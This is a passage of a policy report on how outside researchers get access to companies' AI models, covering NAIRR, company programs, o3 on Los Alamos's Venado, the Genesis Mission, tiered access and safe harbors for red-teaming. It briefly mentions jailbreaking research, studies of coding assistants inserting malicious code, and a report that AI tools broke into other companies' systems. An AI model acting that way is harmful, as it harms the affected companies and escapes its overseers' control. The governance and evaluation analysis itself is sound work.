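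A few individual cases are public. *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* (Bates) describes a University of Michigan team that used OpenAI's models and Microsoft's and NVIDIA's clouds to look for new energy-storage materials. The team combined language models with a model that predicts molecular properties. The project has little to do with safety or societal impacts, the stated purposes of OpenAI's $1 million. OpenAI may have relaxed its terms, or Microsoft's credits may have paid for the models.

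Researchers at the nonprofit Ai2 thank the NAIRR pilot and Microsoft Azure for inference credits in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), so a company's donation helped Ai2 build a model that anyone can download. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2025) reports a $15,000 award to Yun Huang for a project on using language models ethically in research, though the award may have been for computing time rather than access to a company's model.

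In the Michigan project and the data-portal request, the model was a tool for some other purpose, so black-box access was enough. A chemist who wants suggestions for a battery material, for example, doesn't need the model's activations. But these cases are too few to establish what most projects did. The pilot's subject areas included AI safety and interpretability, so other researchers may well have tested companies' models by sending them prompts.

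Nothing in these accounts indicates that a company let NAIRR researchers examine a private model's internals. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, all of which relied on public computing. They include a model that identifies agricultural pests, a system for planning cervical cancer treatment and a study of how to make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Only one of the five, NDIF, gives other researchers access to models' internals, and it hosts open-weight models.

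OpenMined has come closest to structured access within the pilot, though for data rather than models. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes a project with Concordia University Wisconsin that studied why students drop out, using legally protected student records from several institutions. OpenMined's software can also protect a company's model, as its tests with Google showed. The pilot has a category of award, called Deep Partnerships, for projects in which a private partner works closely with the researchers. A company could use one to let a few researchers run approved code on its model.

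### The new operations center

The NAIRR operations center could change what the pilot offers, but its instructions give it little freedom to do so. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. NSF set out the work in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals that led to the $35 million award.

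NSF asked for an organization that would coordinate the providers, build a new website, support users, measure results and gradually take over the pilot's operations. It did not ask the organization to host models. In a section on "data, models, and tools," NSF asks it to find out what researchers need and to connect resources that others fund or contribute. That section covers datasets in much more detail than models.

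NSF also explicitly bars the center from using the award to buy or run hardware "or other cyberinfrastructure resources" for researchers' projects, which would presumably include a hosted model. The center can't hold competitions to select and fund new resources either, so it couldn't invite companies to bid for a contract to provide model access.

The one exception is that the center may run "ancillary" hardware or services that help deliver other organizations' resources. These might include a gateway that forwards researchers' requests to models elsewhere, which would allow something like the shared API that GovAI proposed in 2022. The new website must also have interactive pages where students and beginners can try certain resources, and a chat window connected to another organization's model would meet that requirement.

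The budget alone wouldn't prevent the center from hosting open-weight models. It averages $7 million a year for five years, while the Czech national service costs about $400,000 a year, including its two main servers, by its operators' estimate. The center may not need to run its own service. UC San Diego, where it is based, also leads the National Research Platform, which already hosts several large open-weight models. The center could add those models to the NAIRR catalog.

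Any change will probably be slow. The center has 12 months to replace the pilot's website and plan how it will handle applications and user support. It has 24 months to complete the handover, after which NSF will review its work. Until then, researchers who want a company's model will probably deal with many of the same people as before.

The center must also develop measures of success. NSF's suggestions include the number of users, their locations, their discoveries and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that credit NAIRR. The center could easily add the number of projects that used each company's model and the kind of access they had.

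### Companies' direct programs

Researchers can also apply to companies directly. The OpenAI Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for work on the responsible use of AI and its effects on society, and particularly encourages applications from researchers who are early in their careers or short of money. At the prices in the data-portal request, $1,000 would pay for 250 studies like GovAI's bias example with 20-token replies, or three with 2,000-token replies.

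OpenAI lists interpretability among the program's topics and asks how its models work "mechanistically". But the credits cover only its publicly available models, so researchers can't use the credits to look inside the proprietary ones.

OpenAI's July 2026 offer of free accounts to 100,000 researchers is much larger. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the program was to start with 10,000 researchers that summer. Approved researchers can invite four colleagues from their institution, and these colleagues count towards the total. If every approved researcher invited four, the first 10,000 accounts would go to 2,000 research groups, and the full 100,000 would go to 20,000 groups.

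The accounts include OpenAI's most advanced public models and its coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI doesn't list API credits among the benefits. The accounts are therefore much better for using AI in research than for studying AI itself. A biologist can use one to analyze a genome or draft a grant application, but a researcher who wants to send a model 10,000 controlled prompts would normally need the API.

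Researchers who study AI models can also get help from a developer through an individual arrangement, without a public program. The acknowledgments in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a paper on how to test AI systems, thank OpenAI for "research access" to several language models and a Microsoft grant program for its support. They don't specify what the research access allowed.

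In Canada, Anthropic gave $1 million in API credits to the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, which decides who receives them, according to the institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*. The institute already ran competitions for research funding and used the same methods for this one, which closed in September 2026. The institute's *Claude API Credit Award* offers up to $10,000 for teams that want to use Claude for programming and up to $100,000 for other research, so the whole gift would cover only ten of the largest awards.

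The institute asks applicants how they will use AI safely, but adds no usage restrictions beyond Anthropic's. It warns them that Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's replies for a time, possibly outside Canada. The donation is a private gift to one university and its partners, so it is much narrower than NAIRR, but it shows that a company will let outsiders choose who uses its donation.

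| Program | Who chooses | What researchers get | Duration | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Outside reviewers, then a committee that includes the providers | Credits or accounts for companies' models, public computing, or both | 12 months; up to 3 for start-up awards | Work in the US; open results; progress reports |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | OpenAI, every three months | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months, with no extensions | A country where the API is available; OpenAI's usage policies |
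| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI | Accounts for ChatGPT and Codex | Through 2027 | A selected university with a high level of research activity; proof of active research |
| Toronto's Claude award | A university committee | Up to $100,000 in API credits | Up to 12 months | A faculty post at Toronto or a partner institution; a safety statement; a presentation and a report |

None of the four promises access to a proprietary model's internals, or a model version that will stay the same until the project ends.

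### What a public intermediary adds

A public program can reach people whom companies leave out. OpenAI's 2026 offer is only for universities that do a lot of research. NAIRR also accepts smaller colleges, nonprofits, government agencies and small businesses with federal grants. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, used the pilot to teach students machine learning on Jetstream2. But NAIRR requires everyone to work in the US. That excludes many others, such as researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris, which was among the first institutions to get OpenAI's free accounts.

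A project can also combine resources from several sources. The Michigan team used three companies' services, and another project could pair a company's model with time on a public supercomputer. CloudBank, a public service, manages the donated Amazon and Microsoft credits, so researchers don't have to make a separate arrangement with each company.

NAIRR's reviewers judge a proposal on its scientific merits, whereas a company may prefer projects that promote its products. Companies still have some influence because their representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Michael and Middelkoop explain that applicants who want only government resources can ask to stay hidden from the private partners. Applicants who want a company's model apparently don't have that option. This hardly matters to a materials scientist, but a researcher who plans to look for embarrassing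 faults in a model would have to disclose that plan to the model's developer first.

Another advantage is that anyone can see who received a NAIRR award, what the project is about and which resources it got. Most of the programs that Lavinda examined published no measure of use or results.

Applying through a public program doesn't seem to save time. A full NAIRR application can take three months, plus up to three weeks to set up access. Someone who just misses a deadline for OpenAI's API credits could wait three months for the next review and another four weeks for the credits to arrive. NAIRR's start-up awards are the quickest of these options, at two weeks plus setup. A public program doesn't offer better privacy either, since each NAIRR provider sets its own rules.

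If a public program offers researchers only ordinary access to models, companies can provide that access without it. OpenAI values its support for outside research at more than $250 million through 2027, about 200 times what it pledged to NAIRR. The company's figure includes work with the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Even so, a biologist at a large university may soon have little reason to write a three-page proposal for access that OpenAI provides for free.

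NAIRR would be more useful if it obtained things that companies rarely offer individual researchers, such as fixed model versions, permission to turn off filters, or a way to run approved code on a model's activations. The operations center must set up a forum where users elect leaders and report what they need. If users ask for deeper access, the center can pass the request to NSF and the companies, but it can't run a competition to buy that access.

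## Companies' models in US government laboratories

NAIRR's researchers use proprietary models on the companies' servers. OpenAI instead installed a private model on the government's supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The Energy Department, which oversees the laboratory, has since started a much larger program, the Genesis Mission, that relies on AI companies for models and computing.

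### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on January 30 that OpenAI would install one of its o-series models, which reason through a problem before they answer, on a supercomputer called Venado. The laboratory would also move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from the country's three main nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share it.

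OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) gives a few of the terms. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. The review is a procedural control of the kind Shevlane described.

An OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and accompanied by armed guards, according to Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists at first used the model for many kinds of research. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, said demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people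 became dependent on it."

On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado for national security research. The laboratory said only that Venado had joined the classified network "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, said scientists would then use the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats.

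### What the public accounts leave out

Information from the laboratory, OpenAI and Vox establishes that the model ran on the government's machine, but it is not detailed enough for another institution to copy the arrangement.

| Subject | What they have disclosed | What their accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | OpenAI delivered them for installation on Venado | Who can read, copy or delete the file; whether it is encrypted; whether OpenAI can demand it back |
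| Updates | The model was o3 in 2025 | Who decides when to replace it, and how a new version arrives |
| Monitoring | OpenAI promised to review nuclear uses and provide cleared advisers | Whether anyone records the prompts, and whether OpenAI's staff can see them |
| Use | Scientists at three laboratories can use the model, apparently much as other people use ChatGPT | The number of users and requests, the price, and what the research gained |

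Because Los Alamos keeps its computers off the internet, OpenAI presumably can't monitor requests from its offices or switch the model off remotely. It would have to rely on the laboratory's staff or its own employees with security clearances for both. OpenAI probably also has to deliver each new version separately, so the laboratory's scientists may have to work with an older model than ordinary customers use, although they benefit from having a version that doesn't change.

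None of the accounts mentions access to o3's activations. Venado's administrators might be able to record them, since o3 runs on their hardware, but OpenAI could prevent this through its contract or software.

### Why universities may not get the same terms

The Venado installation shows that a leading company will sometimes put a private model on a computer it doesn't own, which OpenMined's pilots had not shown. At Los Alamos, OpenAI could rely on guards, background checks and an isolated network. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has mentioned using confidential computing.

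A university would struggle to match these protections. Staff with security clearances have passed government investigations and can go to prison for leaking secrets. Admitting only people with clearances would exclude most of the researchers a public compute platform serves.

When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, several scientific projects lost access to it, according to Vox. This was one of the main reasons the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. If a company installed a private model on the second machine, that would be a much better precedent for universities. Los Alamos's August 2025 announcement mentions a planned machine for basic research but doesn't name any model that would run on it.

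If Vox's dates are right, OpenAI's weights were on Venado for about three months before the move, while scientists used the model for other research. OpenAI may therefore care more about who guards the computer than about whether the research is classified. A guarded national laboratory might be able to host a private model on an unclassified machine for visiting academics, even if an ordinary campus couldn't.

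The purpose of the research also matters. A weapons scientist who uses o3 to help plan an experiment has little reason to publish anything about o3 itself, but a researcher studying when o3 deceives its users has to publish the prompts and the failures, which could embarrass OpenAI. On a classified network, that researcher would also need official approval before taking any results out.

Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI have also worked together on model studies that didn't depend on the Venado installation. In an earlier project, the laboratory planned to have experts carry out a harmless biology procedure with help from GPT-4o, which can process images and speech as well as text. The team wanted to measure how much the model improved the experts' work, as a guide to how it might help someone do dangerous biology. The experiment needed only the model's replies, so OpenAI didn't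 have to share the weights.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to build an American Science and Security Platform that would combine commercial clouds and the national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data, AI agents, models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific challenge.

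The order calls for standard "model-sharing agreements", rules to protect trade secrets, and strict vetting of outside users. But it doesn't specify whether companies should hand over the weights of their private models, run the models for the government on their own servers, or give researchers access to the models' internals.

In December 2025, the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories had either expressed interest or already had relevant projects. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate, so the list is not evidence that the organizations had supplied anything. OpenAI likewise stated an aim, telling FedScoop that it wanted to "enable more researchers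 to use frontier AI models".

### Pledges and delivered access

The program's announcements combine government money with company donations. The Department of Energy committed over $320 million in December 2025 to start building the platform, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reported that the money was largely for projects at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) adds commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. These commitments include research awards, so the $5 billion isn't a budget for hosting models.

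The companies' pledges go through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy launched in February 2026. In July, the department put its partners' commitments at more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models, scientific expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

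The two totals probably overlap, because together they come to $3.2 billion, while *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives an industry total of only $2.5 billion in November. OpenAI's $200 million may also be part of its support for outside research, which it values at more than $250 million.

Nvidia and AMD, which mainly make chips, account for more than 60% of the October total. Their contributions are presumably mostly computing, which researchers can use to train models or run open-weight ones, but not to access private ones. IBM offered up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire. OpenAI's pledge is the largest from a company that mainly develops AI models.

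A pledge of credits is also only an upper limit on what researchers receive. If a company offers $10 million in credits and researchers spend $2 million, the other $8 million costs the company almost nothing. Even the $2 million probably reflects the price customers pay, which can be well above the cost of running the model. The announcements don't include how much credit researchers have spent or how many people have used each company's models.

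The government should have some of this information, because the executive order requires a yearly report to the president on the platform's users and its partnerships with companies. The first report was due on November 24, 2026, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

Some scientists did get access to companies' models. Los Alamos reported in 2025 that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, but this was before Genesis began. The number of additional scientists who can use such models because of the program would be more informative than the value of the pledges.

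### Who can use the platform

Researchers outside the national laboratories can get access, but apparently mainly by joining a project that the department funds. The program's main shared service is the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computers at different laboratories. GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* reports that the first funding round gives 342 organizations, including universities and companies, access to it. The number of research teams this covers is unclear, because a large university could have one team with access or many.

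The department had received more than 5,000 funding proposals by June, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), and it made 278 awards in July, about one for every 18 proposals. Skinner (2026) reports that the department's own laboratories lead 87 of the projects. Large teams had to include a private partner when they applied.

Universities did better in the next round. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, and universities lead at least six of them. An MIT-led team will combine AI with supercomputer calculations in particle physics. Another team, led by the University of California, Irvine, will use AI to map and manage underground sources of geothermal energy.

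These projects use AI to study other subjects. Researchers who study AI models themselves may find it harder to qualify, since the order's priorities are fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. NAIRR, by contrast, lists AI safety and interpretability among its subjects. The order also provides for fellowships and internships at national laboratories with access to the platform, which might suit a student who isn't part of a funded team.

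It is also unclear how much the platform would offer outside users. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* promises access to "state-of-the-art models" but doesn't name any company's models. It describes the service as a tool for the department's own scientists, some of whom are using early prototypes.

Lee describes one such team for the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team uses the platform to transfer files and schedule the computing that reconstructs images. The team could already do both, but the new tools are easier to maintain and to share with other facilities. It also looked forward to an "Inference as a Service" feature for models it develops itself. Such hosting could be very useful to laboratory scientists, but it isn't structured access to a company's model.

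### The first year and the budget

Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson in November 2026 that it was making good progress but was "limited by funding". The consortium had grown from about 40 organizations in July to around 70. This growth supports Gil's view that many organizations want to take part, but it is weak evidence that their work has made science faster. Gil was also asking Congress for more money at the time, so the interview is better evidence of the program's needs than of its success.

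Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee instead proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Congress has not yet agreed on a final budget, so the laboratories are operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on December 11.

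The companies' pledges are more than five times the Senate committee's figure, but they can't easily replace that money. Gil said that preparing the government's scientific data for AI still required a huge amount of work. Staff have to find old measurements, correct the labels and decide who may see the data, and computing credits don't pay their salaries. A program with plenty of donated computing but too few staff could leave much of the computing unused and still depend on its suppliers for the rest.

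Some people worry that the program is taking money from other science. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A year-by-year comparison of the department's spending on other research would help settle the question. If experiments did lose funding, the platform could eventually suffer too, because its models need new measurements as well as old ones.

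### An open-weight model for the laboratories

The Department of Energy is also trying to reduce its need for private models. On August 7, 2026, it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). It invited companies, universities and research institutions to contribute through a website at Argonne, and gave first-round applicants until August 14 (Department of Energy, 2026).

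The first planned model is Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes it as a system that can carry out scientific computing tasks and keep a reproducible record of what it did. Arcee, a US company, leads development, and scientists at the national laboratories contribute expertise.

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for wanting open weights. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, adapt it to a narrow field or keep the same version for years, without depending permanently on a company's API. The department also warns that open weights don't remove the need for access permissions, testing and audit logs, which a laboratory has to provide if it runs the model itself.

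Whether scientists choose Genesis-Science-1 will depend on how well it works, and the announcements describe plans without giving test results. A scientist who already has access to a company's best model may not switch to a weaker one just because its weights are open. For researchers who study models, though, open weights could make Genesis-Science-1 more useful than o3 on Venado, even if it is weaker. Argonne's inference service or NDIF could host Genesis-Science-1.

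## Who gets access, on what terms, and who answers for misuse

A platform that offers a model has to decide who may use it, what they may do with it and who is responsible for misuse. These rules matter most for private models, because researchers the platform turns away can't download the model and run it elsewhere.

### Tiers of access

Under GovAI's 2022 proposal, NAIRR's users would have easy access to most models but would have to apply separately for those with a high potential for misuse. Heim and Anderljung also suggested, in their comments that June, restricting what researchers can ask certain models or how they can modify them, and monitoring the API for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. The idea of tiered access came from a Stanford proposal for access to government datasets.

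Heim and Anderljung proposed separate tiers for computing time. A researcher with a small grant would describe the planned work and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. A project with a very large grant would go through a longer review and might need an outside audit. It might also have to let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for finding flaws. They based the tiers on computing because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because it is hard to predict how people will use a general model.

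Computing time is a reasonable measure of risk for training a model but a poor one for using a finished model, since ten thousand short prompts take the same computing time whether they are about grammar or nerve agents. A platform that hosts models therefore needs the tiers based on misuse. It should apply them to each version of a model separately, because the same chatbot might belong in the lowest tier with its filters on and in the highest without them.

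A model's tier should also drop when people can download something equally capable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, similarly exempts a model from its security requirements for protecting weights if a more capable model is already available for download.

### An application to test a model's knowledge of biology

Suppose a virologist and two computer scientists at a state university want to know whether a company's model could help someone make a dangerous virus. They need a version that doesn't refuse their requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Their application might go through the following steps, which combine NAIRR's existing process with stricter rules others have proposed.

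1. **Identity check.** The platform confirms that the university employs all three people. For a model this risky, it should check everyone who will see the answers, including any students who join later.
2. **Review.** Outside reviewers judge the method, and a biosafety specialist judges whether the questions are too dangerous to ask. The specialist might tell the team to ask about a harmless virus instead. The company then decides whether to supply the version without refusals.
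3. **Access.** Whoever runs the model, usually the company, opens temporary accounts that can do only what the plan requires. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could otherwise use a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack.
4. **Logging.** The operator records the prompts. Automatic monitoring will flag most of them, since the team is asking about dangerous viruses on purpose, so a person has to compare them with the approved plan. If someone starts asking how to break into a network, the operator suspends the account and tells the platform.
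5. **Publication.** The team shows its findings to the company and the biosafety specialist, who advise on what to leave out. The team then decides what to publish, unless its contract gives someone else that power.

This project needs approval from the platform, the specialist and the company, and the company's approval is currently the hardest to get. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a program that offers outside researchers free credits for the company's standard models, without fine-tuning. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" outside the program. OpenAI has let a panel of experts use a model without refusals, but it invited them itself.

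### Selection by the company or by an independent panel

A company has good reasons to want the final say over who gets access to its model. It knows things about the model's dangers that it may not want to tell a panel, and it suffers most if an approved researcher leaks something. But a company with the final say would be choosing its own critics. Anthropic gives credits for scientific research on topics it considers high priority, which is reasonable for a gift but would be a bad way to choose who examines the company's products.

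Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs, and that applicants without connections might never get a reply. This comes from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so it is evidence that people had this complaint but not of how often it was justified.

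Longpre and colleagues propose that companies let trusted universities, nonprofits and government bodies choose which researchers get access, and they suggest trying this with NAIRR. Each organization would get its own API keys and approve its own people. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that the scheme would achieve little if companies accepted only a few partners or kept out critical ones, so they want NAIRR to help choose them.

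An independent panel could also make mistakes, and it would lose less than the company if it approved the wrong person. One solution is to let the panel choose projects and allow the company to object only on security grounds, in writing and by a deadline. The company could still protect itself, but it would have to give a reason that others could examine.

Whoever pays the researchers can influence them too. One developer told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, that it paid some of its outside evaluators but didn't make payment depend on their findings (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). An evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to embarrass a client. A public platform could avoid this by paying evaluators itself.

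### Responsibility for misuse

Under Longpre and colleagues' scheme, each partner organization would be responsible for any misuse through its API keys. This would give a partner university a strong reason to check its researchers carefully. The proposal doesn't specify whether a university would just lose its keys after misuse or also have to pay for the damage.

The choice of who answers for misuse would affect who takes part. If a whole university could lose access because of one dishonest student, honest colleagues would be punished for something they couldn't have prevented. If universities had to pay damages, small colleges might be afraid to join. It would be fairer to suspend the project first, and the university only if it had ignored warnings or skipped checks it had promised to make.

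Whoever runs the model should answer for their own mistakes. If a thief uses a researcher's stolen password, the researcher may have been careless, but the operator could have required a second form of identification. The platform's contract should settle who is responsible in such cases before anyone gets access. Otherwise, the university, the platform and the company will each have a reason to blame the others.

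### Vetting and well-known institutions

In 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* asked applicants for their institution, their role, links to their most relevant research and any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles, but for only two or three sentences about the planned research. Such a form helps a company spot impostors quickly. But the company learns much more from it about applicants' reputations than about their ideas, so the form favors people who are already established.

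The EU's code defines competence more broadly. Members of an evaluation team can qualify through a doctorate, recognized publications, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. A student might still qualify as part of an experienced team. Outside evaluators must also have suitable information security, which a small college may lack. A public platform could help by giving everyone a secure workspace.

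Companies can fairly object that there is no agreed way to tell whether an outside evaluator is competent. The European Commission called for participants in a workshop on the independence and qualifications evaluators should have. Members of its existing network of evaluators only had to mention their membership and show a focus on the topic. This made it slightly easier for people already involved to join the discussion of who qualifies.

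Strict vetting makes sense for a team testing a model's knowledge of viruses, but much less for a student comparing how a public model answers men and women, since anyone with an ordinary account can ask the same questions. A platform that applies its strictest checks to every model will mostly exclude newcomers without making anyone safer.

### Logs and unpublished ideas

Logs help an operator trace misuse and can also protect honest researchers. If the company accuses the biology team of looking for a weapon, the team can use the logs to show that every prompt followed the approved plan.

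The logs also contain the team's unpublished ideas, and the company reading them may have its own researchers working on the same problem. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn of a similar difficulty with monitoring the use of AI chips, which could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. The safeguards they recommend include excluding small-scale computing and developing monitoring methods that protect privacy.

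The EU's code limits what a company can do with outside evaluators' tests. Before a model's release, the company can't store or analyze the prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. After release, it can use evaluation results only to assess and reduce serious risks. It can't train models on the tests unless the evaluators agree.

The rule for tests before release protects researchers well but makes dishonest researchers harder to catch. A public platform could keep the logs itself and show the company only the parts needed to investigate a suspected breach. For low-risk models, it might record only who used the model and how much they used it, and delete those records when the project ends.

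### Review before publication

A company that sees a paper before publication can point out an exposed trade secret or fix a dangerous flaw before others learn of it. But if the company can delay the paper indefinitely, it can in effect veto publication. It would have little reason to delay favorable findings, so the published results would make its models look safer than they are.

A deadline can keep companies from delaying the publication of researchers' findings indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues would have researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after reporting it. Under the EU's code, a company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk substantially worse.

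The biology team's findings could easily be such a case, and the rule doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement. An independent biosafety specialist would be a better judge than the company, which might want the delay for other reasons, or the team, which wants its paper published.

Leaving dangerous details out of a paper makes its results harder to evaluate. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to report how they drew out a model's abilities, what software they used and how much effort they allowed, because these choices can change the result considerably. In a study of dangerous biology, an attacker would want the same details. The researchers could publish their success rates and describe their method in general terms, then deposit the exact prompts with the platform so that other approved researchers can check them.

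### Legal protection for good-faith research

In 2024, the terms of service of popular AI systems banned many common safety research methods, including jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work. Midjourney gave no refunds, so such suspensions could soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

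Researchers also feared lawsuits. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material. It was unclear how either law applied to someone who bypassed a chatbot's safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies to make two promises. In a "legal safe harbor", the company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. In a "technical safe harbor", it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize these researchers' accounts. The company also offers independent review of research proposals, appeals against suspensions, and reinstatement for researchers it has penalized by mistake. Researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming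 other users, and delete any private data they come across.

These promises give researchers little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did under their policies at the time. A company could conclude afterwards that embarrassing research hadn't been in good faith.

One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This is convincing for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less so for suspensions, because a criminal whose account stays open during an investigation may get what they want before it ends. Applicants for the most dangerous models therefore still need to be reviewed before they get access.

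A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing a model for hate speech or bias isn't clearly security research. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test a safeguard.

Companies and regulators have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it was unclear exactly what either term covered.

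The EU's code goes further. Companies that sign it promise not to take legal or technical action against outside evaluators for their tests or what they publish. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws.

The code's promise appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has given access under the code, so a student who finds a flaw while using an ordinary account probably gets no protection. The promise also doesn't include the independent appeals that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions.

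### Access under the EU's code

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, including by demanding access to models.

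Before release, a company must have qualified outsiders test the model as well as its own staff. It should give them access to activations and gradients where appropriate. After release, it must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's written reasoning, if there is any;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that doesn't refuse requests.

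The company must publish its criteria for choosing which evaluators get access after release. It can provide access through an API, on its own hardware or on someone else's premises. A public platform could therefore offer to host the tests, but the company doesn't have to accept.

On paper, the biology team would do much better under these rules than in Anthropic's program for outside researchers, because the code provides for a version without refusals. But a company needn't give outsiders this access if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also release a model without outside tests if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

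The rules cover only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed they would apply to five to 15 companies. The code also focuses mainly on extreme dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. A researcher who wants to know whether a model summarizes some patients' records badly would probably have no claim to access.

### What government testers get

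Government testers can see models that most academics can't, often before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to let US national security agencies examine the models most capable of hacking. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as a request for previews before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release.

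The administration settled the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official didn't immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

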